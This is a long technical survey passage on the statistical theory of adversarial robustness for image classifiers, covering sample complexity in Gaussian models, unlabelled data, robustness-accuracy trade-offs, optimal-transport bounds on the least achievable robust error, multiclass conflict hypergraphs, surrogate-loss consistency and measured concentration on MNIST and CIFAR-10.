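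The gap is much smaller in realistic dimensions. With 3,072 coordinates, as in CIFAR-10, and the same scaling of σ, the averaged classifier needs only five examples to reach 1% robust error at ε = 1/4. The lower bound does not rule out success with even one example until there are around a million coordinates. The theorem therefore does not explain why adversarially trained networks do so much worse on new CIFAR-10 images than on their training images. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust training, and their experiments give this some support. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy did.

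### What the sample reveals about the mean

The lower bound starts from a random μ with standard Gaussian coordinates. After seeing n examples, a learner's best description of μ is another Gaussian, centred at

m = (n/(σ² + n)) · (average of the yᵢxᵢ).

From the learner's point of view, a new input of class y therefore comes from a round Gaussian centred at ym. The adversary has seen the same examples. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract ym from the input. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so any classifier is wrong half of the time.

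The adversary need not cancel μ itself, whose coordinates are typically four times as large as ε = 1/4. It is enough to cancel the part of μ that the sample has revealed. Each coordinate of m has variance n/(σ² + n), so the expected robust error is at least

½ · P( √(n/(σ² + n)) · ‖v‖_∞ ≤ ε ),

where v is a standard Gaussian vector and ‖v‖_∞ is its largest coordinate in absolute value. This largest coordinate is around √(2 ln D), which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.

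The proof covers every learning method, linear or not, even with unlimited computation. It uses one perturbation per class, so the same perturbation works on many inputs and against many classifiers. But it relies on the data being Gaussian, because a shifted Gaussian can coincide exactly with another Gaussian.

### Binary inputs remove the gap

Schmidt and colleagues' second model shows how much that shape matters. Every input is a string of D numbers, each +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite ideal strings, θ and −θ, and each coordinate of an input agrees with its class's ideal string with probability ½ + b. If b is at least a constant times D^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%.

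For D = 10,000, b = 0.123 is enough, so a coordinate agrees with the ideal string 62% of the time. Even the linear classifier with exactly the right weights θ fails on nearly every input at ε = 0.37, because the adversary can lower the score by εD = 3,700 while the average score is 2bD, about 2,460. Every other linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth at that radius. At smaller radii a robust linear classifier may exist, but learning it takes at least on the order of ε²D/ln D examples. When ε is close to b, this is again √D up to a logarithmic factor.

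A nonlinear classifier avoids the need for extra examples by first rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1. Rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so robust error equals ordinary error, and one training example gives 1% for both. This works only because the data never take values between −1 and +1. MNIST is similar, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds and needed far fewer training images for the same robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

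The need for extra samples therefore comes from the distribution. In later distribution-free theory, robustness does not raise the worst-case sample requirement. The Gaussian example is compatible with this because its gap arises on a distribution where ordinary learning needs exceptionally few samples.

### Replacing labels with unlabelled inputs

Robustness mostly requires a classifier to be consistent around typical inputs, and a learner can find typical inputs without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used this idea to show that unlabelled inputs can supply nearly all of the extra data that robust learning needs in the Gaussian model (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

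They set σ² = √(Dn₀), so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most one third. With labelled data alone, 4ε²√(Dn₀) examples give an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. Their alternative is self-training:

1. Average yx over the n₀ labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Use this classifier to guess the labels of the unlabelled inputs.
3. Average the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, to get the final weights.

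Self-training also reaches 0.1% robust error, with n₀ labels and 288ε²√(Dn₀) unlabelled inputs, provided ε²√(D/n₀) is large enough. For D = 10¹⁰, n₀ = 100 and ε = 1/4, it needs 100 labels and 18 million unlabelled inputs, while the fully labelled method needs 250,000 labels. Without unlabelled inputs, no learner can do much better than chance with fewer than 339 labels.

Wrong guesses do little harm because most guesses are correct. A correctly guessed label adds μ to the sum and a wrong one subtracts it, so with high probability the average still contains at least a sixth of μ. As the number of unlabelled inputs grows, the noise in the average shrinks and the direction of the weights gets closer to that of μ.

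If only half of the unlabelled inputs come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise, the method needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total. Two other papers from 2019, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, also prove that unlabelled data can replace labels in Gaussian models.

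On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, their network classified 62.5% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method trained without extra images. This 2019 record is now mainly of historical interest. Their SVHN experiment is a cleaner test of the theory. Adding 531,000 images without labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and using their true labels added at most one more point. On CIFAR-10, self-training without adversarial training produced a network that classified 96.4% of clean images correctly but none under attack.

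### How fast a learner approaches the optimum

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues matters most when there are far fewer examples than coordinates. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar study the opposite case, in which the number of examples n is large and the learner's robust error approaches the optimum. They allow any covariance matrix Σ shared by both classes and any convex perturbation set symmetric about the input.

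Their measure of difficulty is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. Let z be the allowed perturbation that brings μ closest to zero, with distances measured relative to the noise. The ratio is

r = 2 · √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ),

and the optimal robust error is Φ(−r/2). For round classes and an ℓ2 adversary, r/2 is (‖μ‖ − ε)/σ, as in the two-Gaussian formula.

Two problems with the same ordinary difficulty can have very different values of r. With σ = 1, D = 10,000 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, the optimal ordinary error is about one in a billion both when every coordinate of μ is 0.06 and when μ is 6 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere. In the first case, the adversary can cancel all of μ, and the optimal robust error is 50%. In the second, the adversary can only reduce the 6 to 5.94, and the optimal robust error is still about one in a billion.

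The estimator that attains the optimal rate follows the definition of r. It computes the sample mean and the sample covariance, finds the worst shift z for these estimates, and uses the weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z) with the estimates in place of the true values. Its excess over the optimal robust error is at most of the order of

r · e^(−r²/8) · D/n.

For every learner, the excess on the hardest problem with ratio r is at least of order e^(−r²/8) · D/(rn), so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of r². To prove the lower bound, Dan and colleagues shift the two classes towards each other, as in the two-Gaussian example, and show that the robust excess on the original classes is at least the ordinary excess on the shifted ones. Every ordinary Gaussian problem with signal-to-noise ratio r can be produced by shifting the classes of some robust problem with the same ratio, so the known lower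 bound for ordinary learning also applies to robust learning.

The plain average of yx, which Schmidt and colleagues used, converges to μ, the best direction for unperturbed inputs. The best robust direction depends on μ − z, so the average does not generally converge to the robust optimum. For example, let D = 50, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and let μ be 1.1 in one coordinate and 0.1 in each of the others. The optimal classifier gives the other 49 coordinates zero weight and has a robust error of 15.9%. The average converges to the classifier with weights μ, which uses those coordinates and has a robust error of 19.9%.

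The more the adversary lowers r, the more robustness slows learning. With ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and an ℓ2 radius of 1, the exponential factor is e^1.5 (about 4.5) times as large as without an adversary. With ‖μ‖ = 10 it is about 13,000 times as large, but the robust excess is only on the order of 10⁻¹⁷ · D/n. Very large slowdowns therefore tend to occur when both errors are already negligible.

### When examples and dimensions grow together

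Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, derive exact limits instead of bounds. They let n and D grow with a fixed ratio δ = n/D and analyse linear classifiers that minimize a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, on the worst perturbation of each training example.

The behaviour changes abruptly at a critical ratio δ*. Below it, some linear classifier almost certainly gets every training example right under attack. Above it, almost certainly none does. For round classes with σ = 1 and ℓ2 attacks, their formula can be rewritten as

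δ* = the largest value of (1 − s²)/F(ε − ‖μ‖s) for s between −1 and 1,

where F(u) is the mean of max(u + g, 0)² for a standard Gaussian number g. With ‖μ‖ = 2, the critical ratio is 20.7 examples per coordinate without an adversary, 6.0 at ε = 0.5 and 2.1 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, every classifier has a robust error of at least 15.9% on new data, yet a linear classifier can have none on a training set of 2D examples.

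Below the critical ratio, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin under attack. An ℓ2 adversary lowers the margin of every example by the same amount, ε times the length of the weight vector, so the adversary does not change the best direction. Adversarial training therefore changes neither ordinary nor robust accuracy in this case. Adversarial training against ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks changes the direction and lowers ordinary accuracy.

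Above the critical ratio δ*, ℓ2 adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy. With ℓ∞ attacks, ordinary accuracy first improves and then declines as the training radius ε grows, and the turning point depends on δ. Increasing ε also lowers δ*, so a single dataset can move from below the critical ratio to above it, and ordinary accuracy can fall, rise and fall again.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate the accuracies using a comparison theorem for Gaussian random processes, which reduces the training problem with D weights to one with a handful of numbers (seven below the critical ratio). The calculation requires Gaussian inputs and a linear classifier. It also covers only one training method, so it doesn't determine the best possible trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy at a given δ.

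### A conflict that more data cannot remove

Some of these losses in accuracy come from limited data or the training method. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which even a learner with unlimited data cannot achieve both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy.

The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise, and D weak features, each Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. For D = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign almost always matches y. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y.

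| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Strong feature only | 5% | 5% |

No classifier combines the advantages of both. Suppose a classifier has an ordinary error of 1%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of those. If the adversary shifts the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier assigns at least four fifths of such inputs to the other class, so at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs, are still classified correctly under attack. The remaining 5% cannot raise this figure, because classifying any of them correctly under attack would use up some of the 1% of ordinary errors. Robust error is therefore at least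 81%. For an ordinary error of 4%, the same argument gives at least 24%.

This trade-off holds for every classifier, linear or not, and hardly depends on the Gaussian distribution, since it only requires that the adversary can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training objective determines which side of the trade-off a linear classifier falls on. With a slightly larger η, minimizing the ordinary support vector machine loss gives over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while minimizing the adversarial loss gives 95% on both, which is the accuracy of the strong feature alone.

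The conflict depends on which label counts as correct after the perturbation. In a typical attacked input, the weak features favor the other class so strongly that, among ordinary inputs like it, that label would be more common by over a million to one. A classifier that changes its answer is following the evidence, and this is an error only under the original-label definition. Image classifiers would face the same conflict if small perturbations could erase real evidence about the label, as they do here, and not just features that people would ignore.

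### Unequal classes and hidden structure

For two spherical Gaussian classes of equal size, the same classifier minimizes both standard and robust error under ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the classifier that minimizes standard error can differ from the one that minimizes robust error, as in the example with 49 weak coordinates. Dobriban and colleagues derive the optimal robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes of unequal size and find that the tradeoff between the two errors grows as the class sizes become more unequal.

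The cause can be seen in an example with ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and an ℓ2 radius of 1, where 10% of the data is positive. The optimal classifier predicts positive only if the coordinate t along μ exceeds a threshold. An attack effectively moves the class centres from 2 and −2 to 1 and −1. The classes then overlap more, so the optimal classifier relies more on which class is more common, and its threshold doubles.

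| Threshold on t | Ordinary error | Robust error | Positives missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, best for ordinary error | 1.2% | 8.7% | 33% |
| 1.10, best for robust error | 1.9% | 7.0% | 54% |

The robust classifier gains mainly by giving up on more of the rare class. The exact thresholds depend on the Gaussian model.

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, look for natural distributions without this conflict, and show that low-dimensional structure can allow a classifier to be nearly optimal for both ordinary and robust error. To see how, suppose the input consists of 100 identical copies of t. The best classifier averages the copies, and an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 can shift the average by only 0.1. The best thresholds for ordinary and robust error become 0.55 and 0.58, and either gives a robust error of about 1.5%. An ℓ∞ adversary with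 radius 1 could still shift every copy by 1, so repetition alone doesn't protect against that attack.

The conflict also occurs outside parametric models such as these. For general smooth distributions, Zhang and colleagues find ranges of ε in which a learner with the optimal rate for ordinary error must have a suboptimal rate for robust error.

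## 2019 to 2024: the least robust error any classifier can reach

Shifting two balanced Gaussian classes towards each other gives the lowest robust error any classifier can reach on them. In 2019, two groups found a formula for this optimal robust error that works for any two classes. Bhagoji and colleagues published it first, and Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof a few months later in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. Unlike the isoperimetric inequalities, the formula gives an exact value, which can be well above zero even when some classifier has no ordinary error.

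### Pairing the two classes

Let the two classes be equally likely, and let X₀ and X₁ be random inputs from class 0 and class 1. A coupling draws them together as a pair. Define D_ε as the lowest probability, over all couplings, that the paired inputs lie more than 2ε apart:

D_ε = min over couplings of P( d(X₀, X₁) > 2ε ).

Then

optimal robust error = ½ · (1 − D_ε).

No classifier can do better. Under any coupling, if two paired inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both. The adversary can therefore move either input there, and any label for the midpoint is wrong for at least one of them. Since each class supplies half of the data, robust error is at least half the probability of drawing such a pair. The coupling that makes these pairs most common gives the strongest bound.

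The remaining step is to use duality to find a classifier that reaches this value. Let A be a closed set of inputs and A_2ε its expansion by 2ε. If a class-1 input lies in A and its partner lies outside A_2ε, the two are more than 2ε apart. In every coupling, the paired inputs are therefore more than 2ε apart with probability at least P(X₁ in A) − P(X₀ in A_2ε). By Strassen's theorem, a classical result about couplings, the largest value of this difference over all closed sets equals D_ε.

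Take a set A that attains the largest value, and let the classifier answer 1 on the ε-expansion of A and 0 everywhere else. A class-1 input in A is safe, because the adversary cannot push it out of the region where the classifier answers 1. A class-0 input outside A_2ε is safe too, because the adversary cannot push it into that region. Robust error is therefore at most

½ · [ 1 − P(X₁ in A) + P(X₀ in A_2ε) ] = ½ · (1 − D_ε).

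At ε = 0, D_ε is the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, and the formula gives the lowest possible ordinary error. Pydi and Jog show that the lowest possible robust error is 50% when one class can be turned into the other by moving each point at most 2ε.

The 2ε threshold assumes that the midpoint between two inputs is also a valid input. If inputs are whole numbers and ε = ½, the adversary cannot change any input, yet neighbouring inputs are exactly 2ε apart. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether the perturbation sets of two inputs overlap. Their condition also covers attacks that are not defined by a distance.

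### The Gaussian classes again

For Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ, Pydi and Jog construct the best coupling explicitly. They shift the negative class by 2ε towards the positive one, after which the two densities overlap in an area of 2Φ((ε − ‖μ‖)/σ). The coupling pairs each input from the overlapping part with the point 2ε further in the direction of the shift, and pairs the remaining inputs arbitrarily. Optimal robust error is therefore at least Φ((ε − ‖μ‖)/σ). The linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the centres attains this bound, so both the classifier and the coupling are optimal.

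With ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 1, the coupling brings 31.7% of pairs within reach, so the lowest robust error any classifier can reach is half of that, 15.9%. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, every pair is within reach and a constant classifier is optimal. Beyond that point the linear classifier is worse than guessing, with a robust error of 84% at ε = 3.

The obvious coupling is often not the best one. Consider two Gaussians on a line with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1, and let ε = 0.1. Pairing the inputs in order, smallest with smallest, puts every pair exactly 1 apart and gives no bound. The best coupling puts 69% of pairs within 2ε = 0.2 of each other, so the optimal robust error is 34.5%.

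Pydi and Jog also solve the case of unequal variances, where the best boundary depends on ε. For two Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the best boundaries are at ±1.36 without an adversary and ±2.35 for ε = 0.5.

Bhagoji and colleagues also apply the formula to learning. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, it gives the lowest expected robust error that any learner can reach with n examples. For 10¹⁰ coordinates, σ = 206 and ε = ¼, the best learner needs about 425 examples to reach 1% robust error. Earlier bounds had placed this number between 52 and 1,850. The best learner needs fewer examples than the averaged classifier because it ignores every coordinate whose estimated mean is below ε, since the adversary could cancel those coordinates.

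### Ten points on a line

For a finite set of inputs, the formula becomes a matching problem. Let ε = 1, and suppose each class has five equally likely inputs.

| Class | Inputs | Inputs the best classifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 8, 11, 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 3, 7, 10, 16, 24 | 3, 10 |

Two inputs conflict if they belong to different classes and lie at most 2 apart. There are five conflicts: 1 with 3, 2 with 3, 7 with 8, 8 with 10, and 10 with 11. A coupling can use each input only once, so we need the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no input, called a maximum matching. Here it consists of 1 with 3, 7 with 8, and 10 with 11. (Starting with 8 and 10 would allow only one more pair.) Three of the coupling's five pairs are therefore within 2ε, so D_ε = 2/5 and the optimal robust error is 30%.

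The best classifier gets 3, 8 and 10 wrong under attack. Every conflict involves at least one of these inputs, so the perturbation sets of the other seven do not overlap across classes. A classifier that changes its answer at 4.5, 9, 13.5, 18 and 22 therefore gets all seven right under attack. Three inputs are enough because, by König's theorem, the smallest set of inputs that touches every conflict is the same size as the maximum matching when there are two classes. Without an adversary, a classifier could get all ten right.

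### Bounds from tails and distances

Any coupling gives a valid lower bound, even if it is not the best one. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, uses this to derive bounds from a few facts about each class. Let Δ be the distance between the centres of the two classes, and suppose that in either class an input lies further than t from its centre with probability at most T(t). By the triangle inequality, a pair more than 2ε apart must contain an input more than ε − Δ/2 from its centre. So for ε above Δ/2,

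optimal robust error ≥ ½ − T(ε − Δ/2).

The published theorem has ε/2 in place of ε, which makes it valid but weaker.

Because the bound is general, it can be loose. For Gaussian classes with 3,072 coordinates and an ℓ∞ adversary, the bound with a standard estimate of T guarantees 49% robust error only at ε = Δ/2 + 5.2σ. The lowest achievable robust error is already 50% at ε = Δ/2, because the adversary can then cancel the whole difference between the means.

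Both Pydi and Jog and Dohmatob also derive a bound from the Wasserstein distance W_p, which is W₂ with p-th powers and roots in place of squares and square roots. With the threshold at 2ε, it is

optimal robust error ≥ ½ · [ 1 − (W_p/(2ε))^p ].

For the two Gaussian classes, W_p is 2‖μ‖ for every p, so the bound is positive only when ε exceeds ‖μ‖, where every classifier already fails half the time. Pydi and Jog consider such bounds often too loose for practical use.

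Another of Dohmatob's bounds extends the shift argument from Gaussian classes to any two classes. It may also explain the "universal" perturbations researchers had found in experiments, where a single small change fools a network on many images.

### Image datasets, and what a sample misses

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, linked the conflicting pairs and computed a maximum matching. For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the minimum robust error was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5, where an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Pydi and Jog used a different pair of classes and found a minimum of zero on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii as high as 40/255, five times the usual 8/255.

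For ℓ2 attacks, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the error of adversarially trained networks with the lowest error any classifier can reach. The networks did worse, and the gap grew with the attack radius ε, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging above a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet an adversary needed by far the largest radius on CIFAR-10 to force every classifier down to chance, which means its classes were the best separated of the three.

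A value of zero means only that no two sampled images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, not that a robust classifier exists for new images. Gilmer and colleagues found that the closest two of 10,000 random points on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions were 1.25 apart. If a coin toss decided each point's label, no classifier could have a robust error below 50% on new points, at any radius. But the lowest robust error on the sample would be zero for every ε below 0.62, since a classifier could give everything within ε of a sampled point that point's label.

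On average, the minimum error computed from a sample is lower than the true minimum, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample. More data reduces this bias very slowly. Dohmatob notes that the number of examples needed to estimate the transport cost grows exponentially with the dimension. The sample value is more useful as a test of training, since it shows how well some classifier could have fitted the same images.

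Pydi and Jog tried to obtain more informative bounds by replacing each image with a Gaussian distribution centered on it, so that the classes overlap. With a standard deviation of half the mean distance between images of the two classes, their lower bound for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3 is 25%, compared with zero for the images themselves. The zero bound implies that images from different classes are more than 6 apart, so the standard deviation is above 3, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. The 25% bound therefore applies to images overwhelmed by noise and implies little about recognizable photographs.

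### More than two classes

With three or more classes, conflicts between pairs of examples are not enough to determine the lowest possible robust error. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the graph of conflicting pairs with a conflict hypergraph. Its hyperedges are groups of examples, each from a different class, whose perturbation sets share a point.

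They also let the classifier answer at random. The adversary knows the probability of each answer but not the outcome of the draw. Let q_v be the lowest probability of a correct answer anywhere in the perturbation set of example v. At a point that several perturbation sets share, the probabilities of the different labels add up to 1, so

the sum of q_v over any hyperedge ≤ 1.

Dai and colleagues prove that a classifier exists for every set of nonnegative numbers q_v that satisfies these constraints. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore the optimal value of a linear program that maximizes the average of q_v, weighted by the probability of each example.

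Three equally likely examples at the corners of a triangle, each from its own class, show what groups add. Let ε = 1 and let all sides have length 1.9. Each pair of perturbation sets overlaps, but no point belongs to all three. A classifier that splits its answer equally between the two possible labels wherever two sets overlap is right half of the time, so the optimal robust error is 50%. A classifier without randomness can protect only one corner and has a robust error of 67%. If the sides shrink to 1.7, the centre of the triangle is within reach of all three corners, and 67% becomes the best that any classifier can do. (The published formulas for this example give the accuracy but call it the loss.)

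Because of this jump, a very small error in an estimated distribution can change the optimal robust error by 1/3. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a sequence of three-class distributions that all have an optimal robust error of 1/3, although their limit has an optimal robust error of 2/3. Along the sequence, the third class stays slightly too far from the other two for an adversary to move its inputs to the same point as theirs. In the limit, an adversary can move inputs from all three classes to one point.

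García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim independently found the same three-class example. They also developed a theory for continuous distributions using multimarginal optimal transport, which couples all the classes at once instead of two at a time. Dai and colleagues describe that theory as exact and more general than their own, but its numerical method gives only approximate values for a dataset.

The exact linear program quickly becomes too large. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, which gives about 10³⁷ possible groups, so Dai and colleagues counted only groups of up to four examples. Leaving out larger groups amounts to giving the classifier a short list of labels that includes the correct one, so the result is still a lower bound. For an upper bound, they constructed a deterministic classifier by choosing examples that do not conflict. Finding the best set of such examples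 is NP-hard with three or more classes, but an approximation was good enough. The two bounds almost met at the radii researchers normally use and diverged only at ℓ2 radii of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

In practice, the larger groups hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, including the 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four did not change the lower bound. In problems with three classes, groups of three made a difference only once the optimal robust error exceeded 40%. Combining the optimal values for separate pairs of classes was much faster but gave a much weaker bound. In 2025, Penka applied column generation to these problems. This technique solves a huge linear program by starting with a small part of it and adding variables as needed.

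On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships, an adversarially trained network's robust error did not fall much below 60% at a radius where the optimal error was close to zero. This gap between the network and the optimum was much wider than in the two-class experiments, and larger networks narrowed it only slightly. Dai and colleagues could not determine whether the networks were unable to represent a better classifier or the training failed to find one.

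The constraints on q_v do not depend on how we count errors, so they also give lower bounds for any loss that falls as the probability of the correct label rises. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies this extension.

### Which side moves first

Robust error is defined with an adversary who sees the classifier before choosing a perturbation. If the adversary must instead commit first to a rule for changing inputs, possibly a random one, and the designer then chooses the classifier, the lowest achievable error is the same or lower. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which it is the same.

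For two classes, the best coupling gives the adversary's rule. In the ten-point example, the adversary moves 1 and 3 to 2, 7 and 8 to 7.5, and 10 and 11 to 10.5, and leaves the rest alone. Every classifier is then wrong on at least three of the ten inputs, the same 30% as before. For any finite dataset, the general result follows from linear programming duality, because the dual of the classifier's program describes the adversary's rule and has the same value.

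With three or more classes, the theorem requires a classifier that may randomize. In the triangle with sides of 1.9, the adversary can send each corner to the midpoint of one of its two sides, chosen at random, and any classifier is then wrong at least half of the time. A designer who chooses a classifier after seeing this strategy can achieve 50% error without randomizing, but one who must choose first and may not randomize can do no better than 67%.

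Dohmatob concludes from the two-class theory that practitioners should train normally on data that already contain the attacks, instead of generating new attacks during training. But even when the two values are equal, a classifier that responds well to a fixed attack is not necessarily robust. In the ten-point example, a classifier that answers 0 at 2 and 7.5, and 1 at 10.5, makes only three errors against the fixed attack. An adversary who can react to this classifier can make it misclassify 3, 7 and 11, and also either 8 or 10, since both can move to 9, so its robust error is at least 40%.

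For continuous distributions, but not for finite datasets, these theorems also need conditions that ensure the probabilities exist. Robust error is the probability of an expanded region, and expanding a measurable region can make it non-measurable, leaving its probability undefined. Pydi and Jog avoid this by considering only classifiers that output 1 on a closed set, and by modeling the adversary as a measurable random rule. Bhagoji and colleagues allow all measurable classifiers but put mild conditions on the perturbation sets, and prove that some classifier attains the optimum.

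### Surrogate losses

Training usually minimizes a surrogate loss φ(y·f(x)) instead of the number of errors. Here y is +1 or −1, the sign of the score f(x) is the predicted label, and φ decreases as its argument increases. Frank and Niles-Weed extended the existence and minimax theorems for two classes to such losses. They also determined which surrogates are consistent, meaning that robust error always approaches its minimum as the robust surrogate loss approaches its own.

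Convex losses, such as the hinge and logistic losses, are not consistent under adversarial perturbations, although these two are consistent without an adversary. Suppose both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε/2. The adversary can move any input to any point of the ball, and a constant classifier attains the optimal robust error of 50%. For a convex loss φ, the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is at least φ(0), so the lowest possible robust loss is φ(0). Now let f be a small number δ > 0 on one half of the ball and −δ on the other. The adversary can move every input to the half where f has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100%. But the robust loss is φ(−δ), which approaches the minimum as δ shrinks to 0.

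Frank and Niles-Weed showed that a surrogate is consistent for every distribution exactly when the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is smaller than φ(0) for some score s. The ramp loss from the generalization bounds satisfies this condition, because the average is ½ at s = γ and φ(0) is 1. But the ramp loss is not convex, which makes it harder to minimize.

Convex losses fail only for some distributions. Frank showed in 2025 that, under reasonable assumptions about the distribution, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique in a suitable sense. It is not unique in the example, where always answering +1 and always answering −1 are equally good.

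## 2019 to 2026: measured limits on image data and the best trained classifiers

At the usual attack radii, it is possible for a classifier to have zero robust error on the sampled images of CIFAR-10. But trained networks make ordinary errors, and a classifier with ordinary error p has an error-region robust error of at least h(p, ε), where h is the concentration function. Nobody knew h for images, so it was unclear how much concentration could explain the robust error of real networks. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated h directly from image datasets.

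### Searching for the error region that grows least

A sample alone cannot determine h. Two different photographs are almost always more than ε apart, so if any 1% of the sampled images formed the error region, its expansion would contain hardly any other sampled image. The estimate would be about 1% for nearly every distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search only a simple family of sets. They prove that if the sample gives the probability of every set in the family, and of every set's ε-expansion, to within δ, then the estimate for an error of p is within δ of the range between the family's true values for p − δ and p + δ. Expansions of simple sets can be complicated, so many families fail this condition. When the group tried sets defined by a neural network, the results did not carry over to new images.

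For ℓ∞ attacks, the error region is everything outside a union of T boxes. For ℓ2 attacks, it is a union of T balls, and its expansion is a union of larger balls. Under mild conditions on the distribution, the smallest expansion in either family converges to h as T grows, provided there are at least T⁴ sampled inputs.

The theorem assumes that the search finds the best set for the sample. Finding that set is a hard combinatorial problem, so the group used heuristics. For ℓ∞ attacks, the algorithm ranks training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, groups those with the shortest distances into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The error region then consists of unusual images far from these clusters. A binary search adjusts how many images go into the clusters until the region outside the boxes has the required probability.

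Any region found this way gives an upper bound on h, since another region might grow less. The estimates are therefore upper bounds on the robust error that concentration makes unavoidable, and the true amount may be lower. The table compares them with the robust error of the best trained networks of the time, at similar ordinary error.

| Data and radius | Error region | Its ε-expansion | Network's ordinary error | Network's error under attack |
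|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.4% | 8.3% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.2% | 29.2% | 12.7% | 53.0% |

For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, concentration seemed to explain most of the network's robust error. On CIFAR-10 it left 24 percentage points unexplained.

### Half-spaces lower the estimate

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, tested the box search on a standard Gaussian with 784 coordinates, for which the smallest possible growth is known. A region of probability 5% must grow to at least 26.0% when expanded by an ℓ∞ radius of 1. The best region the box search found grew to 89.8%, so its estimates could be far too high. A search restricted to half-spaces found a region that grew to 26.4%.

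Half-spaces are a natural choice because they grow least in Gaussian space under the ℓ2 distance. The group extended this lemma to ℓp distances with p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞, and to Gaussians with any covariance matrix Σ. If A has probability Φ(α), then

P(A_ε) ≥ Φ( α + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ ),

where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch a vector, with lengths measured in ℓp. For a standard Gaussian this factor is 1, and a half-space that depends on a single coordinate attains the bound.

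Half-spaces are also easy to work with because their ℓ∞ expansions can be computed without approximation. The half-space w·x + b ≤ 0 expands to w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖₁. The best direction w is one along which the images vary a lot while ‖w‖₁ stays small. The algorithm starts from the principal components of the data, the directions of greatest variation, and raises their entries to various powers to find better candidates.

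The next table gives the probability of each region before and after expansion, measured on test images.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.2% → 3.6% | 1.2% → 1.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.2% → 9.9% | 1.3% → 2.0% |
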